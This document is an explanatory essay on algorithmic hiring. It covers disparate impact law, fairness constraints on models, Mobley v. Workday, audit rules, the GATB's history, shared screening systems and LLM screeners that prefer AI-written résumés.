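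These methods would probably be no more lawful in a system that isn't a test. Kim considers a model that ranks people and then selects the same percentage from each group, which is how within-group referral worked. Even if section 106 did not apply, the fixed proportions would still face the Supreme Court's long-standing objection to quotas.

A less obvious option is to give the model each person's group as an input and let it learn different weights for each group. Bent imagines a city whose written exam predicts performance well for white firefighters and badly for others, while a field test does the reverse. The city might weight the written exam at 75 percent for white candidates and 25 percent for everyone else. This would violate section 106 even though its purpose would be accuracy.

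Computer scientists have a good reason to want this option. Cynthia Dwork, whom Bent quotes, gives the example of a majority whose smart students go into finance and a minority whose smart students go into math. A model without data on group membership will learn to select finance students and miss the able minority students. Adding that data lets the model treat the two subjects as equivalent.

The GATB shows that more accurate predictions can also hurt the lower-scoring group. The common formula predicted slightly better ratings for Black workers than they received, so a model that learned a separate formula for them would have lowered their predicted performance. Its designers could truthfully have said that it fit the data better. A ban on using group membership protects applicants from that adjustment as well as from the committee's. Kim thinks some uses of race when making a prediction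 should be lawful, but this is among the least legally secure options because changing the applicant's race would change the score for the same résumé.

### One formula for everyone

Developers can instead use group data only while they build the model. Suppose training looks for the formula with the lowest value of

prediction error + λ × gap between the groups' average scores

where λ (lambda) is a number the developer chooses to set the importance of the gap. If formula A has an error of 100 and a gap of 0.5, and formula B has an error of 102 and a gap of 0.2, training picks A when λ is 5 (102.5 against 103) and B when λ is 10 (105 against 104). The finished model never sees anyone's race or sex, and it scores everyone in the same way.

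Some legal scholars think this avoids disparate treatment, and several vendors advertise that they work this way. Kim is more cautious, noting that a developer who used racial data to find close proxies for race, then trained a model to use them to exclude Black applicants, would plainly be breaking the law even though race was not an input to the model. Kim considers the law unclear when the aim is to remove an adverse impact. Critics also object that the method can reduce accuracy and hurt some members of the group it is supposed to help. For example, if the model learns to give less credit for experience that men more often have, women with that experience lose credit too.

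The case is stronger when a developer chooses between models that predict equally well. Kim points out that different decisions in building a model can produce models that are equally accurate but rank individuals differently. There is then no single correct ranking, so choosing one model over another doesn't displace anyone from a correct position. Such a choice existed in the GATB's Family V, where different weights would have reordered the applicants with hardly any effect on accuracy.

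In the earlier table, at a validity of 0.3, narrowing the score gap from 0.9 to 0.5 standard deviations nearly doubles a good minority applicant's chance of selection.

Under Title VII, an employer that proves its practice is job-related can still lose a disparate impact case if the plaintiff identifies an alternative that would serve as well with less impact and the employer refuses to adopt it. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) sets out these provisions in discussing how to tell whether an algorithm could be improved. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan et al., 2019) argues that if software can reduce adverse impact cheaply and without much loss of accuracy, it may become the alternative that an employer must adopt.

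The opposing argument is that a developer who picks a model for its racial results is still making a decision because of race. *Ricci* partly supports each side. The Supreme Court would not let New Haven discard a test after seeing who had passed, but it said employers may consider how to make a test fair before they give it. The difference between before and after is clear for a paper exam, but a company that retrains its model every month designs each version while looking at the results of the last one, and no court has said when the design stage ends.

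An employer also has to show that the models are equally accurate at predicting something that matters, such as job performance. Two models that predict clicks equally well may differ in how well they predict performance, and hardly anyone has the data to check.

### Data, targets and proxies

Kim considers some corrections plainly lawful because they remove an unfair advantage rather than create one. If supervisors have rated Black employees lower than equally productive colleagues, a developer can drop those ratings from the training data. White applicants have no right to the biased model, even if they might have done better under it. For the same reason, a developer can collect more data on a group that is underrepresented in the records.

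Changing what the model predicts can do more. Kim describes an algorithm that chose patients for extra medical help by predicting how much their care would cost. Black patients tended to receive less care for the same illness, so they were sicker than white patients with the same score. When researchers had the model predict chronic illness instead, it remained highly predictive and the racial gap shrank considerably. A hiring model might similarly learn from job performance instead of past interviewers' choices. Kim considers this kind of change clearly lawful because it doesn't involve deciding about any individual on the basis of race.

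Proxies, which are details that indirectly reveal group membership, such as a zip code or attendance at a historically Black college, are harder to deal with. Removing a proxy is easy to defend if it has nothing to do with the job. But a gap in someone's employment history might predict performance a little and also reveal an illness, and the law has no clear test for how well a proxy must predict performance before an employer may keep it. Even when a developer deletes a proxy, a model with enough data can usually reconstruct it.

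Karvonen and Marks's method edits a language model's internal representation of race to stop race from affecting the answer. It applies the same operation to everyone, without looking up their race, so it seems much closer to hiding the names on an exam than to adding points, even though it changes results at the moment of scoring, which sounds like something section 106 forbids. This method too is untested.

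### A longer list

The committee's Combined Rules plan would have taken no referrals away from white applicants, but that would not make it legal now. Its second list ranks minority applicants by within-group scores, so some of them would be referred with raw scores too low to get a white applicant referred. If the scores come from a test, the plan uses different cutoffs by race.

A lawful version would lower the cutoff for everyone, which would make the referral list much longer. In the earlier office with 1,000 applicants, the combined plan referred 242 people, including 60 minority applicants. Under the same assumptions, a single cutoff low enough to include 60 minority applicants would produce about 426 referrals, and the minority referral rate would still be only 38 percent of the majority rate. A longer list is little burden for an employer if software does the next stage of screening,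 but that stage may widen the gap between the groups again.

Employers can also recruit more widely before anyone is scored. Kim notes that courts have not treated efforts to diversify an applicant pool as discrimination. Colorado's 2024 AI law went further and excluded the use of AI to expand an applicant pool for diversity from its definition of algorithmic discrimination, but a state exclusion does not protect employers who violate Title VII.

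### Disparate impact after the 2025 executive order

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the disparate impact provisions of any law. The order could not repeal those provisions in Title VII, because only Congress can do that. Applicants can still file a charge with the EEOC and then sue on their own, and states can enforce their own laws.

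Private plaintiffs have the difficult task of identifying a practice, showing that it affects groups differently, and showing that it caused the difference. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related. According to Bent, the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst worry that a model may automatically supply this defense, because companies use models only if they predict something. The case would then depend on whether what the model predicts matters enough to the job. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich would require an employer to explain why its model works if the results also correlate with protected traits.

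The GATB's history favors plaintiffs more on this point than Barocas and Selbst's worry suggests. *Griggs* required a connection to the job. A system trained on clicks or interview invitations predicts those outcomes, but that is much weaker evidence of such a connection than the Employment Service had.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading case on who is legally responsible for AI screening began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software to employers, instead of the employers themselves. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and was rejected for every one. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later.

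Workday replied that it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in her July 2024 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. Title VII counts an employer's agent as an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. Lin contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and discard everyone over 40, where the spreadsheet's maker would have no part in the choice.

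Lin also gave a reason why the employer's responsibility might not be enough. Suppose a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and its customers don't know it does this. The customers would not have discriminated intentionally, so nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination unless the vendor could be held liable as an agent.

The same order held that Workday was not an "employment agency" under federal law. Such agencies find workers for employers or jobs for workers, whereas Mobley had found the vacancies himself. A job site that recommends vacancies does find jobs for workers, as the Employment Service did, so it might count as an agency even if it never rejects anyone. Lin did not decide whether Title VII allows disparate impact claims against employment agencies.

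Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed because knowing that a tool harms a group is not the same as intending the harm. The disparate impact claims went ahead, and in May 2025 Lin provisionally let other applicants over 40 join the age claim.

Several rulings in 2026 expanded or protected the case against Workday. In June Lin held that California's discrimination law could apply to Workday's work at its California headquarters, even when the applicants and jobs were elsewhere. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* explains that under this law the company is responsible for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin also let a plaintiff argue that the software used signs such as medical leave as proxies for disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds,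 according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to allow an early appeal of a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims over age.

In another ruling, in May, a magistrate judge made the plaintiffs' task harder by deciding that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The decision may encourage companies to test their systems, since they can do so without creating evidence against themselves. But people who say a system harmed them may never see the best evidence of whether it did.

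No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. On November 10, 2026, the company asked Lin not to let the case proceed as a class action and to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of those people, that the plaintiffs' expert had no data on applicants' ages, and that each customer configures the features differently. A hearing is due on March 9, 2027.

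Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because most applications end in rejection or silence. A better test would compare selection rates for each group of applicants before and after employers switched a feature on, much as Autor and Scarborough did with the retailer's personality test. Without such a comparison, the plaintiffs could fail for the same reason as those in *Pegues*, who could not prove adverse impact.

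### Audits and state rules

New York City tried to produce some of this evidence through regulation. Its Local Law 144 has applied since July 5, 2023, to employers that use AI to substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring, as *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) notes. These employers must get an independent audit every year, publish selection rates or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and notify applicants. The law sets no rate that a system must reach. The audit measures adverse impact but doesn't test whether the system predicts anything about the job.

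Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such tools and employers largely decide for themselves whether their software is covered. But the city's checks were weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while auditors who reviewed the same companies found at least 17. The maximum penalty is $1,500 a day for each violation (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but it deters few employers if nobody detects violations.

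State rules vary more in their methods:

- Illinois has forbidden employers since January 2026 to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Employers must also tell people when they use AI in hiring.
- California's civil rights regulations have covered automated hiring systems since October 2025. They require employers to keep the systems' data for four years, and they make testing for bias, or the lack of it, relevant in a discrimination case.
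- Colorado's 2024 law would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed it in 2025, before it had taken effect, until June 30, 2026.

The European Union's AI Act treats software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Providers of such software will have to manage risks, document how it works, check its training data for bias and make human oversight possible. The act also lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. American developers often lack such data, as Workday's case shows for age. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2, 2027.

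### Who answers for a referral

Employers in the 1980s had often been told, or had inferred, that using a government test would protect them from lawsuits. The National Academies committee wanted the Employment Service to correct this belief. In its report's recommendations, it wrote that responsibility for the choice of criteria, and for their effect on the workforce, "lies directly with the employer," even when the government supplies the test.

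That is still the law for employers that buy software. Raghavan and colleagues start from the same rule, and Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims. *Mobley* extends responsibility to the vendor without releasing the employer. This is sensible because an employer that sees only a ranked list is much like one that received GATB percentiles without the conversion tables. It can decide whether to rely on the list, but only the supplier can explain how the scores were made.

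As in the 1980s, an employer whose system selects one group at a much lower rate is caught between disparate impact claims and disparate treatment claims. In 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed that members of a majority group need no more evidence than anyone else to sue for disparate treatment. Race-norming was a legally risky way to avoid this bind before 1991, and it is now illegal. The federal government also no longer enforces both kinds of claims equally, so an employer that worries mainly about federal investigators has less reason to check for adverse impact.

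A developer has more freedom than the Employment Service, which had one fixed battery of tests. The developer can change the system's target, data or formula before anyone applies, and the arguments for doing so are much stronger than those for changing scores afterward. To do this safely, the developer would have to show that the new version predicts job performance as well as the old one, which requires the kind of validity study that few AI matching systems have had.

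## When one system controls access to many jobs

A test that predicts fairly well can still do harm if everyone has to pass it to find work. In its central recommendations for the National Academies, the committee said a single testing system for the whole Employment Service would be dangerous even with a far better test than the GATB. It feared "an underclass of low-scoring registrants" whom no office would ever refer. It also thought some people would do badly for reasons unrelated to the job, such as test anxiety, a disability or poor English. Employers would miss out on abilities the test didn't measure.

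In the 1980s, employers and job seekers used informal methods more than services like the US Employment Service, according to the committee's history from National Academies Press, so someone who scored low on the test could still go to a factory and ask for work. The planners of the VG-GATB system also had a partial remedy, described in the committee's chapter for National Academies Press. Once an office had computerized its files, staff could look for applicants who had received no referrals, or several referrals but no job, and offer them counseling.

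### A test that people could learn to beat

The GATB's time limits were so short that hardly anyone finished any of its written tests. One test gave people six minutes to decide whether the two names in each of 150 pairs were identical. The average score was 47, with a standard deviation of 17. The names were identical in about half the pairs, so someone who marked "exactly the same" 150 times without reading anything would score about 75, which is the 95th percentile on a bell curve.

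The instructions for the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) told people to "work as quickly as you can without making mistakes," which suggested a penalty for wrong answers, but there was none. The best strategy was to fill in every blank, then go back and correct as many answers as time allowed. The National Academies' *Problematic Features of the GATB* says that test administrators would admit this to anyone who asked.

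Guessing also raised scores on the tests meant to measure reasoning and knowledge. The arithmetic reasoning test had 25 questions with five choices each, but the time limit was so short that 90 percent of white test takers could be expected to finish only the first nine. Someone who stopped there and guessed on the other 16 would gain about 3.2 correct answers, or 1.1 standard deviations. The committee estimated gains of about one standard deviation on all four tests of this kind, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 84th.

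Few people were doing this in 1988, when the committee examined thousands of answer sheets from Michigan and Texas. Most test takers had left the later questions blank. The GATB's validity studies had also taken place when little depended on the scores, so test takers had little reason to learn tricks. The committee predicted that the test would lose its validity if it became a well-known gateway to jobs.

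The damage might not show up in a validity study. Suppose half of all applicants learn to fill in answers they would otherwise leave blank, which raises their scores by one standard deviation, and that learning this trick is unrelated to ability. The test's validity falls only from 0.30 to about 0.27. But an office that refers the top 20 percent of applicants will refer about 33 percent of those who know the trick and 7 percent of those who don't.

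Practice also raised scores. When people took a different version of the GATB the second time, their cognitive scores rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation and their perceptual and psychomotor scores by about a third. The gains were larger when they took the same version again. The only coaching study the committee described, from 1963, involved young men with intellectual disabilities. After four or five days of instruction, their manual dexterity scores rose by 1.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 for a group that took the test twice without instruction. Other applicants might gain less, but the committee expected commercial coaching schools to appear, which would put people who couldn't afford them at a disadvantage.

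The time limits may also have affected Black and white applicants differently. In the committee's sample, 50 percent of white test takers were still answering questions halfway through the arithmetic reasoning test, compared with 27 percent of Black test takers. However, the committee saw only slight evidence that speed itself affected the two groups differently.

### The committee's remedies

The service was using just two versions of the GATB, and private counselors, high schools and union apprenticeship programs could get copies. The military, by contrast, introduced three new versions of its aptitude battery about every four years. The committee told the service to produce new versions regularly, restrict access to them, and make the test less dependent on speed. But the existing validity studies might not apply to a test with different time limits.

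The committee also recommended that no one be required to take the GATB and that every office offer another route to referral, so that the test would not become the only way to get one. Under the service's plan, people who refused the test would get the lowest priority for referral. The committee also wanted offices to consider experience, skills and education along with scores, and to encourage employers to consider able people who had not taken the test.

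The committee recommended that counselors continue to refer disabled applicants to jobs. The service offered special test sessions for people with hearing problems but had no version of the test for people with impaired vision, and it had little data on what scores from modified tests meant. The committee wanted counselors to see new vacancies every day and said that no office should fill a vacancy automatically and solely through the VG-GATB system. Otherwise, every good job could be filled by computer before a counselor could suggest anyone.

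### Ten employers and one ranking

A private vendor can now reach employers that never used the Employment Service. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2023, more than 60 percent of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest federal agencies were using software from one company, HireVue. An applicant whom the software rates poorly at one employer may be assessed by it again at the next.

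Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same ten employers, and each employer's software rejects 80 percent of them. If the ten decisions are independent, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. If all ten employers use the same ranking, the chance is 80 percent. The middle column of the table assumes ten different rankings whose scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5 between each pair.

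| Screenings passed | Independent decisions | Scores correlate at 0.5 | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 107 people | 385 people | 800 people |
| One to nine | 893 people | 607 people | 0 people |
| All ten | 0 people | 8 people | 200 people |

The average applicant passes two screenings in every case. Sharing a ranking changes only how the successes are spread among applicants.

Applicants who pass a screening may still not get a job, however. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that a shared ranking need not leave more people unemployed. If ten employers have one vacancy each and use the same ranking, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on. Ten people get jobs, just as they would with ten different rankings. The number falls only if employers leave jobs empty rather than hire further down the list,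 or if they waste time pursuing the same few people. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) examine whether employers can avoid that waste by choosing strategically whom to interview.

This argument addresses the fear of mass unemployment better than the committee's fear that the same people would always be left out. If employers make independent mistakes, an able person whom one employer misjudges has a fresh chance at the next, whereas a mistake in a shared ranking recurs at every employer that uses it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm would take account of new credentials and recent work, so people would not stay at the bottom forever. But someone who can't get hired will have no recent work for the algorithm to count.

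Employers can also lose from sharing a ranking. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two employers who take turns hiring from the same candidates. Each may sensibly prefer a shared algorithm because the algorithm is more accurate than that employer's own judgment, yet the two people hired can be worse on average than if both employers had used their own judgment.

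Suppose, for example, that there are three candidates, and each pair that a ranking puts in the wrong order makes that ranking half as likely. If two employers each hire one candidate using the same ranking, they hire the best two 57 percent of the time. If each uses its own equally accurate ranking, they do so 60 percent of the time, because the second employer's ranking adds new information. The difference is small, so a shared algorithm that is much more accurate would still be better for both. Employers could also combine many algorithms into one, though Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is always practical.

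### One vendor's four million applications

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. The records covered 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish that employer's current employees from other people who had played the games. The models recommended 58 percent of applicants for the average position, and employers usually rejected the rest.

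Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation. If the decisions had been independent, with an average rejection rate of 42 percent, about 3 percent would have got none. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4 percent, or about 21 people, got no recommendation. Chance alone would rarely have produced even one. The researchers also made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and repeated rejection was still more common than chance would explain.

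The cause of the repeated rejections is less certain. Some people may have been poor candidates for every job they applied for, in which case ten unrelated employers would often have rejected them too. The researchers had no measure of applicants' ability. They compared their results with an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies, whose decisions looked independent of one another. But the economists had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences that employers might have agreed on. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the repeated rejection came from using one vendor.

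The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and got results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each of them. People who were rejected everywhere they applied would therefore have been recommended if they had applied to certain other employers. In a more realistic simulation, in which people applied only to jobs connected to those they had already sought, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

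Combining records from many employers can also hide adverse impact. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But 10.6 percent of the individual positions with enough data had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received 26 percent of Black applicants' applications. New York City's official example of a bias audit appears to merge data from different employers, so an audit that followed it could miss adverse impact in individual positions.

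Employers' decisions can become more alike even if they buy different products. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, proposes that systems that share components, such as training data or an underlying language model, will reject the same people more often.

### Applications written by AI

Applicants can now improve a résumé with a language model in seconds, much as GATB takers could have gained points by filling in answers they had left blank. The revised résumé may present real skills more clearly. Wiles and colleagues found that help from an algorithm improved people's résumés and increased hiring (cited in Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*). But if the screener rewards the writing style itself, applicants gain from knowing which tool to use.

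Xu and colleagues tested this with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. They had several models write a new summary for each résumé, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the original. After adjusting for length, tone and other features of the text, they found that the five larger models chose their own version between 84 and 91 percent of the time. Three of these models did so even when human judges preferred the original, though only a few people judged each comparison.

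Much of the models' apparent preference for their own writing may be a preference for AI writing in general. When the models compared their own summaries with another model's, the results were mixed, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. Either way, an applicant who writes without AI help faces the same disadvantage. In a simulated competition for interviews, candidates whose summaries were written by the screening model were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written summaries. The models are now old, and the competition included no human recruiters.

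Telling GPT-4o to ignore who or what had written the text reduced its bias from 82 to 61 on the researchers' scale, where 0 means no preference and 100 means the model always chooses its own version. Adding two much smaller models and taking a majority vote reduced the bias to 30. But the small models could outvote the large one, and the researchers did not test whether the panel chose better candidates.

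### Sending everyone to the same vacancies

A system that advises job seekers can create a different problem by giving too many of them the same advice. Suppose 100 people each apply for one of 100 equally suitable vacancies. If they choose at random, about 63 vacancies will get at least one applicant. If a recommender sends everyone to the same 20, no more than 20 people can get jobs. A recommender that sends each person to a different vacancy could fill all 100.

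*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) describes a large Danish experiment that found crowding of this kind. The researchers gave unemployed people information about vacancies and suggested occupations to consider, and varied the share of job seekers who received this advice by region. Their main sample was 92,063 people receiving unemployment insurance in March 2019, according to the team's conference slides, *Digital Tools and Job Search* (2022). In regions where fewer than half of job seekers got the advice, those who received it worked and earned 8.5 to 9.5 percent more.

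Altmann and colleagues report from their Danish trial that where more people received job search advice, they competed for similar vacancies and reduced one another's chances. A trial that gives advice to only a few people can therefore make a national program look much better than it would be. The Swedish trial found little harm from crowding, perhaps because its lists of jobs were more closely tailored to each person. An agency that wants to expand a recommender should vary the share of people who get it, as the Danish researchers did.

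The VG-GATB system could instead have left employers competing for the same applicants. Each office searched from the top of the list, so it would call the same high scorers for one vacancy after another until they found work.

### Which remedies still fit

Regular new versions make sense for online games and other fixed assessments. Twelve of pymetrics's games were the same for every position, so people could have improved with practice. The company limited practice by reusing each person's results for 330 days, but this meant one bad day could count against someone for almost a year at every client they applied to. Résumé screening has no secret questions to protect, but the employer needs to check whether the system still predicts performance now that applicants write résumés with AI.

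At this scale, employers would find it harder to offer an alternative route to everyone who wants one. The average pymetrics position drew 2,404 applications, too many for people to read. An employer could instead have a recruiter read a random 5 percent of the thousand or so that the software rejected. That would add about 50 applications and give some misjudged applicants another chance. Disabled applicants need more than a 5 percent chance, so they should be able to ask for a person to assess them. Hedden and Raghavan mention Kyle Behm, who was rejected repeatedly and eventually learned that all the companies were using the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for a mental health condition.

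Using several criteria helps only if they draw on different information. Pymetrics built separate models for its clients but trained them all on data from the same games, and some people still kept failing. Work samples or interviews designed for a particular job would do more to make employers' decisions independent of one another. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) similarly treats a shared screening system as a severe bottleneck for anyone it repeatedly rejects.

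Public employment services can still follow the committee's advice on counselors because they have the staff and the vacancies. Most people who apply through a company's website have no counselor. But a vendor that screens for many employers can see when it has rejected the same person ten times, which no single employer can. With the applicant's permission, it could suggest positions where its models rate that person highly, as the VG-GATB planners hoped counselors would do for people who were repeatedly not selected by the computer.
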